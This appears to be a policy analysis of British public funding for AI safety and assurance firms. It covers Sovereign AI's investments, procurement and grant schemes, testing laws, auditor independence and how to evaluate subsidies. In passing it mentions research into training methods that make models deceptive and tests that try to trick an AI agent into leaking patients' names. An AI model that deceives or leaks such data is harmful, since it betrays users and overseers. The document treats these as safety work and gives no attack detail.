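Sovereign AI typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and doesn't disclose individual sums, according to *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The fund's chair, James Wise, said in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) that it backs companies it considers national priorities "on commercial terms". It may lead a funding round or follow another investor. Sovereign AI's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), says the fund invests alongside private investors and has "delegated authority", which presumably means its staff can agree a deal without asking a minister.

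The terms require little of a company. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the law firm Travers Smith, points out that companies don't have to stay in Britain, because the fund relies on incentives. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, which sets out the rest of the package, says that companies receiving investment or supercomputer time undergo checks and must obey the law, including copyright law. It mentions no duty to do safety work. An individual agreement could include one, but the government's announcements describe what each company already makes and mention no changes it has agreed to.

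A start-up can also get up to 1 million hours on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models, enough to keep 114 chips running for a year. If a commercial supplier charged £2 an hour, the full allocation would be worth £2 million, as much as a small share investment, and the founders would give up no shares. However, the fund took a right of first refusal on future investments in several of the first recipients, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Such a right can put off private investors, who may not want to spend weeks examining a company if the fund can then take the deal.

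Trust and assurance is also a focus area for supercomputer time. But one of the four selection criteria is a substantial need for computing power, which favours companies that train large models. A firm that tests another company's chatbot, or audits its usage records, usually needs far fewer chips. Some alignment start-ups would qualify, such as one that trained hundreds of versions of a model to learn which training methods make it deceptive. None of the first six recipients was an alignment start-up. Prima Mente and Twig Bio train models of biology, Odyssey builds models that simulate the world, Cursive and Cosine develop AI agents, and Doubleword makes software for running models cheaply.

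### What the fund has bought shares in

The fund's website, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, gives "Trust, Safety & Assurance" as a priority sector and argues that Britain can set the conditions under which people trust AI models without having to build every model itself. These are eight of its share investments up to early December 2026, classified by main product:

| Company | Main product | Category |
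|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Software that makes different kinds of AI chip work together | Computing |
| Ineffable Intelligence | New learning algorithms | AI models |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Medicine |
| OLIX | AI chips | Computing |
| Augur | Software that detects unusual behaviour in public places | Physical security |
| Potential Sciences | AI for chemistry and drug design | Science and medicine |
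| Fractile | AI chips | Computing |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI | Defence, with some AI testing |

OLIX was the fifth company to receive a share investment, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, so the table leaves out one earlier investment and perhaps some later ones.

None of the eight is mainly an AI safety or assurance company. The share rises to one in eight if Agon counts, and to two in eight if "security" includes Augur. Augur should not count, because its work does not protect anyone from a faulty or hijacked AI system, though a headline such as Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) could easily suggest otherwise. Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in security start-up Augur* explains that the company's software protects public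 spaces and infrastructure by tracking incidents across cameras and other sensors. The fund is giving Augur supercomputer time to train on larger sets of footage, which may make stations safer.

Agon is harder to classify. Its simulator could show whether an AI tool still works when an enemy disrupts its communications, which is slow and expensive to test in the real world. For an army that relies on the result, this is a form of AI assurance. But companies will also use the simulator to train military AI, and Agon's chief executive wants European systems to "outperform adversary capabilities", according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much of the new money will pay for testing and how much for making weapons more capable.

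Eight investments are too few to show that the fund is neglecting safety. If it chose at random among five equal priorities, it would have a 17% chance of making eight investments without picking a safety company. The fund may also have had few safety companies to choose from. Several of the best-known independent evaluators are non-profits and can't sell shares, and a company that protects AI agents may find an American investor first.

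### Small stakes in large rounds

Some of these companies had other sources of money. In November 2026 Fractile raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, from investors including CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If Sovereign AI invested £10 million, the top of its usual range, it supplied less than 2% of the round and owns less than 0.2% of the company. The round would probably have succeeded without that money, and Fractile is unlikely to design a different chip because of it. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year, before the fund joined a further round of at least nine figures.

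According to its strategy, however, the fund usually invests early, where its backing can have an "outsized impact" on a start-up. In response to critics who thought the investments too small, Wise said sums of this size could change a company's course. That is plausible for Potential Sciences, which was raising its seed round and also received supercomputer time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). But at least seven other investment firms joined the round, as did individuals such as Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Agon's $70 million round also had well-known private investors.

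The fund could have good reasons to take a small stake in a popular company, since it may learn what British chip designers need or make a founder a little less likely to move to California, but neither has much to do with AI safety. Because the fund invests on the same terms as private investors, it can't help an evaluator that hopes only to break even.

### A contract for safer AI agents

Sovereign AI's procurement scheme can tie money to particular work. It opened on 31 August 2026 with up to £100 million and four challenges. One of these, in partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, is on the risks of AI agents. The fund's staff, the departments involved and independent experts assess bids against published criteria, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Winners keep the intellectual property they create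 and can sell their products elsewhere. The government may also pay part of the price in advance.

Applicants to the agent challenge can build a method that lets an organisation's head of information security judge the risk of a specific agent in a specific setting, ideally automatically. They can also, or instead, reduce that risk through the agent's design, monitoring and controls on what it may do. The method has to cover failures as well as attacks. For example, a firm might assess an agent that schedules hospital appointments by trying to trick it into revealing patients' names, and then by cutting off its access to the appointments database to see whether it invents free slots.

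The Air Force's experience suggests that this is a sensible way to write a specification, because it defines the problem and leaves the solution to the firm. The government also prefers products that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. That makes the work more useful to the public, although a firm that gives away too much of its product will have less to sell.

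The challenge is narrower than its title, "Enabling safe AI agent adoption", might suggest. Its customers are organisations that want to use agents, and private investors are already funding products for them. It doesn't cover testing the leading developers' most capable models and publishing the results, which private investors are least likely to fund. The government also wants solutions that support adoption "at pace". Honest testing will sometimes show that an agent isn't fit to use, and a department in a hurry may not welcome that finding.

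The scheme announced its first two winners on 2 December, three months after it opened, which is quick for government purchasing. Arondite won £3.1 million to help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword won £2 million to give the government cheaper access to AI models, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Neither contract is for agent safety.

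The contracts specify the work. Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output in 18 months, and Arondite has to add two new capabilities to its platform. But the Royal Navy already used that platform, and Doubleword had already tripled the efficiency of running models on a public supercomputer. The government seems to be paying both companies to go further in a direction they had chosen, much as In-Q-Tel often did.

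*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the trade association techUK, had argued in April that Britain was investing heavily in AI without closing a gap in its ability to verify independently what AI systems do. The agent challenge addresses part of that gap, but the Arondite contract does not, even though it is for defence. The contract will let the armed forces replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the system around it, but someone still has to find out whether a model is unreliable and needs replacing.

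### Announced sums and actual awards

The government had increased the procurement scheme to £180 million by the time it named those winners. The two contracts total £5.1 million, less than 3% of that, and the companies will receive the money only as the contracts run. The total for share investments is secret, but eight investments of the usual size would total between £8 million and £80 million.

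The headline figures are also hard to add up. In April the government described Sovereign AI as a £500 million effort and mentioned a "£282 million offer" to support start-ups' research and development, but did not make clear whether the £500 million included the offer. If it did, only £218 million remained for everything else. In October HM Treasury promised the fund another £60 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but a month later the Cabinet Office put the increase at £140 million. The £80 million difference equals the increase in the procurement scheme, so the larger figure probably includes both increases.

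The same Treasury package contains money for AI security, but start-ups can't apply for most of it. It gives the AI Security Institute another £120 million. A £25 million challenge fund will support British "AI and cyber security innovators" as part of a plan to use AI agents to defend the country's computers. The plan applies AI to security rather than making AI itself secure, but an agent that defends a power station needs to be hard to hijack, and someone will have to test it.

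Sovereign AI also offers grants for shared datasets and automated laboratories. Between April and June 2026 it invited bids for grants of $1.3 million to $12 million, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), and it planned a larger programme of up to $215 million, subject to approval. The grants aren't meant for safety work, but their terms would suit it. The fund wants the datasets to be accessible to the companies that need them, and a consortium that includes universities can apply. A carefully checked dataset of AI agents' failures would fit those terms, and private investors would be unlikely to fund one.

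### Money reserved for assurance and alignment

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is much smaller, at £11 million, but all of it is for assurance. The government announced it in September 2025 as part of a plan to develop a market in independent AI assurance. The fund pays for research, prototypes, pilot projects and new methods, especially those that can keep up with highly capable AI, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). It concentrates on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and may also pay for pilots at the government's AI Adoption Hubs, where firms could test a new form of assurance alongside the technology it checks.

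The OECD's entry, last updated in July 2026, lists no recipients and no requirement for private money. The £11 million has been promised, but the entry doesn't show that any of it has been spent. The fund should steer firms better than a share purchase would, because a firm that used a grant for an assurance pilot to build an unrelated product would break the grant's terms. If the fund doesn't require matching private money, firms that investors have turned down can also apply, including non-profits, but officials then have to judge by themselves whether anybody will want the result.

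The sum is also small for the task. If each pilot cost £500,000, the fund could support 22, fewer than three per sector. That might be enough to learn which methods work, but it would not keep an assurance firm in business until hospitals, banks and factories were ready to pay for its services.

The AI Security Institute has also made grants to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 per project for work such as protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse of AI, according to the UK government. The largest award would pay two engineers £100,000 each for a year. That could be enough for a small company to finish a useful piece of research, but hardly enough to build a business.

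The institute's Alignment Project is the scheme closest to long-term safety research. When the institute launched it in July 2025, with £15 million from public and private partners, it offered grants of up to £1 million, free cloud computing and a chance of investment from private venture funders. For the venture funding, the institute only makes introductions, and the private investors decide whether to invest and on what terms. The institute buys no shares, so this is not public co-investment. An introduction can still help, because investors may treat the institute's interest as certification.

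It is not clear whether any firm has raised money this way. If some have, the offer may not be the reason, because an alignment start-up good enough to impress the institute's researchers might have found the same investors anyway. Unlike the grants, which commit a recipient to the project it proposed, the venture offer commits nobody to anything, and once investors own shares, they may prefer whichever part of the work is easiest to sell.

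None of these British schemes has yet produced evidence from a comparison group. Neither Sovereign AI's published terms nor the OECD's account of the assurance fund mentions such an evaluation. Sovereign AI is only eight months old, so it would be too early for results anyway. The supercomputer and procurement competitions judge applicants against set criteria, so officials could keep the scores and compare applicants just above and below the cut-off. But the first supercomputer round had only six recipients and the first procurement round only two winners, so a reliable answer would take a long time.

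### Schemes in other countries

An assurance firm in the United States mostly has to use general technology programmes, such as the Air Force's open competitions. A company that tests AI agents could offer to test one that schedules aircraft maintenance, if someone in the Air Force wanted the results. The contract would commit the company to that work. Unlike the British schemes, these competitions have a published cut-off study, although it didn't report separate results for AI safety firms.

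To support its enforcement of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including ways to assess the risks of general-purpose AI models. A winning firm has to deliver what the contract describes, and the Commission gets no shares. Enforcement gives the Commission a lasting need for such tests, so a firm has more reason to expect further orders than it would after a one-off research grant. But the contracts don't give a young company spare cash to develop a product before it has anything to deliver.

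### Government stakes in AI developers

Some proposals go much further and would have governments own part of the leading AI developers. The United States set a precedent in chipmaking in August 2025, when it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for grants it had already awarded.

Buying a government stake in a large AI developer is different from co-investing in a start-up. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can raise billions privately, so the government would be investing to share in their profits or influence their decisions, not to fund work that lacked money. A minority stake would do little for safety on its own, since the other shareholders would still prefer the more profitable product. A majority stake, or a special right to delay the release of a dangerous model, could change what a developer does. But the government would also have a financial reason not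 to delay a release, because every delay would reduce the value of its own shares.

A government that owned enough of a developer could make it pay for independent testing, which would help assurance firms more than most of the schemes above. The government could also require this of every developer by law, without buying any shares.

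## How should public money for AI safety and assurance firms be designed?

A government with £10 million for AI safety and assurance firms could buy shares alongside private investors, award grants, pay for tests of AI systems, promise to buy a tool that meets a stated standard, or provide free computing power. It could also require companies to have their AI systems tested, which might do more than any of these at much lower cost to taxpayers.

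### Five ways to spend £10 million

The value of the safety work that a scheme causes, its yield, is the product of three numbers:

**yield = money spent × additional share × safety share**

The additional share is the extra spending by firms for each pound of public money. It can exceed 100% if public money attracts private money that would otherwise have gone outside AI safety. The safety share is the part of the extra spending that goes on safety work. If £10 million of public money leads to £5 million of extra spending, and 40% of that is on safety, the yield is £2 million of extra safety spending.

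The least familiar of the five methods is the promise to buy. The government promises to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet, and firms that meet a set standard can claim the money. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion promise of this kind for pneumococcal vaccines. Three vaccines had qualified by 2020.

The numbers below are illustrative and describe a security firm that protects AI agents and has several private investors competing to fund it. Nearly all its work is safety work, so the safety share is 90% for every type of funding. Only one in ten public share purchases makes possible a deal that would otherwise have failed, but each of those also brings in an equal amount of private money, so the additional share is 20%. The firm would have rented most of the computing power anyway, and had already planned much of what a grant or a promised purchase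 would pay for. A contract adds more because nobody else would have ordered tests of the government's own systems.

A general software-testing company in a region with few investors might have a quarter of its engineers testing AI systems for safety. For such a company, six in ten public share purchases lead to a deal that would not otherwise happen, but the managers split the new money between safety and other work in the same proportions as before. A grant or contract instead commits the company to particular work. A promise to buy is less useful because many such companies can't afford to develop a product before anyone pays for it.

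| | Security firm: additional share | Safety share | Yield | Software tester: additional share | Safety share | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched equity | 20% | 90% | £1.8m | 120% | 25% | £3.0m |
| Grant | 30% | 90% | £2.7m | 80% | 80% | £6.4m |
| Testing contract | 60% | 90% | £5.4m | 80% | 90% | £7.2m |
| Promise to buy | 40% | 90% | £3.6m | 40% | 90% | £3.6m |
| Free computing power | 10% | 90% | £0.9m | 50% | 30% | £1.5m |

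For the security firm, the ranking depends on the additional share. Equity would match the contract if three deals in ten, rather than one, depended on the public fund. For the software tester, equity has the highest additional share but comes fourth, because three-quarters of the extra money goes on other work. If 60% went on safety, equity would match the contract, and if the company did only safety testing, equity would come first with a yield of £12 million. So matched equity suits a specialised safety firm that can't raise money elsewhere.

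The contract comes first in both cases only if the department would not have bought the tests anyway. If the department would have paid for them from its ordinary budget, the additional share is zero.

The table also leaves out repayment, which is the best argument for buying shares. If a government buys shares in a firm that didn't need the money, it still owns the shares, whereas it would have lost a grant. Britain's Future Fund had kept or recovered about 65% of its money by March 2025. At that rate, £10 million of equity would have a final cost of £3.5 million. Each pound of final cost would then buy 51p of safety work at the security firm, compared with 54p under the contract, and 86p at the software tester, compared with 72p under the contract. But a firm that private investors have refused will probably repay less than average, and the government has to do without the money for years.

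### Shares or results?

One argument for public equity is that private investors leave too early, while a public fund could wait longer. A venture fund that has to repay its backers may sell a company before its safety product has found a market. The buyer may then drop the product or keep it from competitors.

Sovereign AI is the most prominent British advocate of public equity for AI start-ups, but it pitches founders on what the state can offer besides money. "Any serious VC can write a cheque", it says on its website, where it promises to match private investors' terms and add "the unique powers of the British State". That offer helps a founder who needs a supercomputer, but it doesn't solve the problem of an early sale. A fund with 4% of a company usually can't stop a sale, since shareholder agreements often let a large majority force the rest to sell.

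A patient public fund could instead buy the shares of the investor who wants to leave. The money would go to that investor rather than to hiring engineers, so it would add safety work only if the company would have done less of it under another owner. This case for public equity is narrow, but reasonable when several competing developers rely on the company's tests.

*AI safety prizes* (Delaney, 2026) instead proposes awarding prizes after the fact to the research that made the most progress. The government would then pay only for work that proved valuable, and wouldn't have to guess in advance who would do it. Delaney thinks prizes work best when the target is clear but nobody knows who will reach it. If there is an obvious candidate, Delaney would fund them directly.

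A company competing for a prize needs money before it wins, which private investors might provide in return for a share of the winnings. In *What happened to impact markets*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggests that founders with charitable aims set up ordinary companies. These could take investment from non-profit funders, or revenue from non-profit buyers that offer a prize or a purchase commitment. A government could act as the buyer and let investors choose which companies to fund.

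The results then depend on how well the standard is written. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, which favours this approach, concedes that the firms it attracts will be "laser focused on whatever we specify" and may leave once they have been paid. Delaney suggests purchase commitments for hardware, such as devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Officials can test whether such a device works, but Delaney is pessimistic about writing a detailed standard for solving alignment, or even a narrow part of it.

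Tools for testing AI agents fall between these. A government could promise to buy any tool that finds 80% of the faults planted in a set of agents, with few false alarms. Firms would then build tools to find planted faults, which may differ from accidental ones. The government would also have to keep the agents secret, or firms could tailor their tools to them. A promise to buy therefore makes sense for a well-understood fault, such as an agent that leaks its passwords. A grant is better for a danger that researchers are still trying to define.

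### Would testing rules create the market?

Customers for AI assurance already exist in Britain. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted 524 companies in the market, with 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. The average company therefore had about 24 employees and £1.9 million of output. The government thinks total output could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year from 2024.

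These figures overstate the demand for independent testing, because third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market. The government also says incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. Testers told it that customers were reluctant to share information about their systems and that qualified staff were hard to find. The quality of the products on sale is also uncertain. The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

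In response, the government planned a professional body, a skills framework, guidance on sharing information and the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. These may improve the supply of assurance, but none of them obliges anyone to buy it. Certification of AI products was outside the scope of the government's AI assurance roadmap. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported that demand was growing anyway in regulated sectors such as finance, health and defence. If so, firms that serve those sectors may need less public money.

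A legal duty to test would directly create demand for assurance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first American state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, starting in 2028. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Very few companies meet both conditions. If ten did and each paid $3 million a year for audits, the market would be worth $30 million a year, enough to pay about 150 auditors $200,000 each.

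Start-ups that test models might get little of that money. The auditor has to check whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, which a large accounting firm could do with some technical help. The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a developer that didn't mind the publicity might save money by skipping it.

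California's law is a weaker source of demand. By 2028, the state must set up a system for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* doesn't require any company to hire one. An audit can count as evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, though it doesn't settle the case. The law may help customers recognise a competent tester, but they still need their own reason to pay for one.

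Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that American proposals focus too much on developers and catastrophic risks, and that the duty to get an independent test should depend on how an organisation uses AI. The same model might need a test when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. This rule could create a much larger market for testing. If 5,000 organisations each bought a £20,000 test every year, they would spend £100 million a year.

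Compulsory testing could create a large market for tests that are easy to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours wider auditing but warns that creating demand can encourage auditors to do poor work quickly. (Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from such demand.) Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that public testing bodies have the authority to test advanced models but need outside expertise to do it well. Without that capacity, it expects rules to produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance".

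Testing rules would reduce the need for subsidies by giving customers a reason to pay for tests. Some subsidy would still be needed, because the rules would give auditors no reason to share better methods with competitors. Public grants can pay auditors to develop and share those methods. Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge spent just over £500,000 on four teams developing ways to audit AI for bias, and their solutions are now public.

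Rules also affect when public equity is useful. Once rules require companies to buy tests, investors will want to own testing firms, so public share purchases will mostly replace private ones. A firm might need public money earlier, while it trains staff for audits that are not yet required. Even then, private investors may fund it if they trust the government to enforce the rule.

The cheapest rule would apply to the government's own suppliers. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public AI contracts, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. Suppliers would raise their prices to cover some of the cost, but the government would not need a new subsidy scheme or an economy-wide law.

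### Conditions on public money

Suppose a public fund invests anyway and attaches conditions. A company can satisfy many of them on paper without changing what it does.

If the fund pays when a company reaches milestones, the company can propose milestones for work it had already planned. The fund could ask for the plan the company has shown private investors and pay only for work that isn't in it. Co-investors would worry about late payments. If £1 million of a £2 million round depends on a milestone and the company misses it by two months, they may have to put in more money or let the company fail. They may also want the company to drop a product tied to a milestone if customers don't like it.

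Ring-fencing, or reserving money for safety research, has a different weakness because a company can use the public money to replace its own spending. Suppose a company had planned to spend £1 million of its own money on safety research. If it receives a £1 million grant reserved for that research, it can spend the grant on the planned work and move its own £1 million into marketing. Every public pound goes on research, but the company does no more research than it had planned. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which lists AI assurance among its focus areas, does not cover routine operating costs or anything spent before the award. These rules do not stop a firm from using a grant for new work it would have funded anyway.

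A better condition would require the company to spend at least a set total on safety research, £2 million in this example. Investors would dislike it because a company short of cash would have to protect its research budget while cutting the staff who bring in revenue.

If the fund requires the company to publish its methods, the company can publish a vague description or last year's version. Some secrecy is justified, since developers could train their models on published test questions and improve their results without making the models safer. The fund could have an independent laboratory check the full method in confidence, and publish the parts that don't give away the questions. Co-investors would still fear that a larger competitor would copy the method before the company earned anything from it.

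Investors are least willing to accept conditions that limit a later sale or a change of product. Suppose they expect a one-in-four chance of selling the company for £100 million and otherwise get nothing, so the company is worth £25 million to them. If a public veto over the sale deters the highest bidder and cuts the likely price to £80 million, the company is worth £20 million. To raise £5 million, the founders would then have to sell 25% of it instead of 20%.

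A determined company could also get around the veto. A buyer could hire its engineers and license its software without buying the company. The company could also keep its safety product on sale with one engineer maintaining it while everyone else worked on something new. A public body that mainly wants to keep using the tool could instead ask for a permanent licence that continues after a sale. This would put off fewer buyers than a veto and be easier to enforce.

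The ring-fencing example suggests that officials should test any condition by asking what the company would do differently the day after signing. If nobody can name a task, a hire or a release that would change, the condition will mostly produce paperwork.

### Who should own an auditor?

Ownership matters much more for an auditor than for a company that makes a security tool, because an auditor's product is a judgement that other people have to trust. The toolmaker can have almost any shareholders, as long as the tool works.

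Sovereign AI owns shares in Ineffable Intelligence, which develops new learning algorithms. If it also bought a stake in a firm that tested those algorithms, an unfavourable report could reduce the value of its Ineffable shares, and a favourable one would look suspicious. Officials might also hesitate to discipline an auditor that the state partly owns, or might send customers to it when a competitor would do the job better.

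Money from AI developers also creates conflicts of interest. The evaluator Apollo Research was among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million from a fund linked to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists charitable donors and names a separate organisation, Meridian Prime, as the fund's administrator. This is a safeguard, but it doesn't remove every reason for an evaluator to stay on good terms with the industry.

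Help can also come as computing power. METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI's models used about $400,000 of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free (the figure is from the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*). An evaluator that needs such help may worry about losing it next time. If a government paid instead, METR might do no more testing, so the money would add nothing under the yield formula, but the investigation would be more independent. It may be better to give free computing power to evaluators like METR than to start-ups that could rent their own.

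Credit-rating agencies illustrate the risk of letting customers choose who assesses them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks paid the agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that understated the risk of bundles of poor-quality mortgages, and lost heavily when house prices fell. The agencies' models were also wrong about house prices, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to banks paying for their own ratings.

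After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. It also created a board, funded by compulsory fees on companies, to inspect the auditors' work. Companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well other ways of paying auditors work, and they recommend more research before choosing one.

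Kalkar and colleagues go further and want developers to pay compulsory fees into a pool. An independent administrator would choose the auditors and pay them from it. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* makes a similar proposal for the leading developers. The idea has a precedent, since American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. But if the state owned shares in one of the auditors, the administrator would also have to be independent of the public fund that held those shares. Otherwise, the pool could become a way to send business to that auditor.

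Voluntary funding pools are less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

A common guideline in other professions is that no client should provide more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Under a 10% limit, an auditor needs at least ten clients, which is hard if it tests only the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in AI. They also want to bar lead auditors from holding direct shares in companies they audit and to require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. Kalkar and colleagues would stop auditors from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find.

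California's law allows the company under assessment to pay the verifier, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That company can't control the verifier, but the law doesn't expressly bar a developer from owning a small stake in it. The state could bar such stakes when it writes the detailed criteria.

Some tests may be too sensitive for any private auditor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a recommendation by Stein and others to use private auditors where risk and information sensitivity are low and the number of audits is high. A public body could then run the tests that involve weapons or state secrets and leave routine ones to private firms.

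The simplest safeguard is for public funds not to buy shares in auditors. A government can support auditors with grants for methods and contracts for tests, and buy shares only in companies that make tools. If it invests in an auditor, it should hold non-voting shares, publish the size of its stake, and have another firm repeat a random sample of the audits. The auditor should also have the right to publish results that embarrass the government.

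### An evaluation built in from the start

If a scheme starts without an evaluation plan, its managers usually lose their best chance to learn whether it worked, because nobody keeps records on the firms they turned down. The plan below would suit a scheme that awards grants or testing contracts of £200,000.

Several assessors would score every application independently. If they typically disagreed by six points out of 100, officials would treat firms within six points of the cut-off as tied and hold a lottery among them. If ministers rejected the lottery, officials could use a strict cut-off and keep the scores.

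Every applicant would agree to report for three years, whether or not it won. A small payment for each report, perhaps £1,000, would help keep rejected firms in the study. Before the draw, each firm would hand over the product plan it had last shown to investors or its board. The evaluator would then collect three measures:

- **Staff time:** the share of engineers' hours spent on safety work, recorded in a few randomly chosen weeks each year.
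- **Releases:** new products and features, sorted by reviewers who don't know which firms won.
- **Use:** the number of outside organisations that ran the firm's safety tools in the past month, and the number of faults they fixed as a result.

Staff time spent on safety work should change first, but a firm can misreport it. Use of that work is the hardest measure to fake and the closest to what the public wants, although it may take years to change. The definition of safety work has to be fixed before the draw, or firms will have an incentive to stretch it.

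The number of firms needed depends on the size of the effect. An award of £200,000 pays for two engineers for a year. Suppose the typical applicant has ten engineers, two of whom work on safety testing. If it puts both new engineers on safety, the share of staff time rises from 20% to 33%. If it puts only one there, the share rises to 25%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting these effects would need roughly this many firms, counting winners and losers together:

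| Effect of winning | Firms in a lottery | Firms in a cut-off study |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work rises by 13 percentage points | 40 | 100 |
| Safety work rises by 5 percentage points | 260 | 700 |
| Chance of raising private money rises from 45% to 60% | 340 | 940 |

(The calculation uses the usual 5% significance level. For staff time, it assumes that firms' shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and that a firm's share before the award has a correlation of 0.7 with its share afterwards. Without the earlier measurement, the study would need about twice as many firms.)

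A cut-off study needs almost three times as many firms because winners also have higher scores, so the evaluator has to separate the effect of the money from the effect of being a better applicant. In either design, officials should recruit extra firms in case some close or stop reporting.

Britain's £11 million assurance fund could make 55 awards of £200,000. If it chose all the winners by lottery from 110 closely matched firms, it could detect a rise as small as about 8 percentage points. That would be enough to detect the effect if most winners put both engineers on safety work, but not if they typically put only one there. Finding 110 such firms would also be hard in a market of 524 companies, many of which don't do independent testing. To enlarge the sample, several countries could run the same scheme and combine their results, or one country could combine several years of awards.

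A fund that buys shares is much less likely to get a clear answer about its effect, because it makes few investments. At Sovereign AI's usual £1 million to £10 million per company, £10 million pays for between one and ten. The fund should still keep the plans and later records of companies it turned down, since these can show whether those companies raised the money elsewhere and what they built. The records won't give a reliable average effect, but they can reveal obvious deadweight, where public money pays for work that would have happened anyway.

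With enough applicants, officials could also compare contracts with grants. They could randomly assign firms in the tied group either a £200,000 testing contract or a £200,000 grant, then compare how much safety work each group did after the money ran out. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would again take about 260 firms. Because every firm would receive money this time, the trial would cost £52 million.
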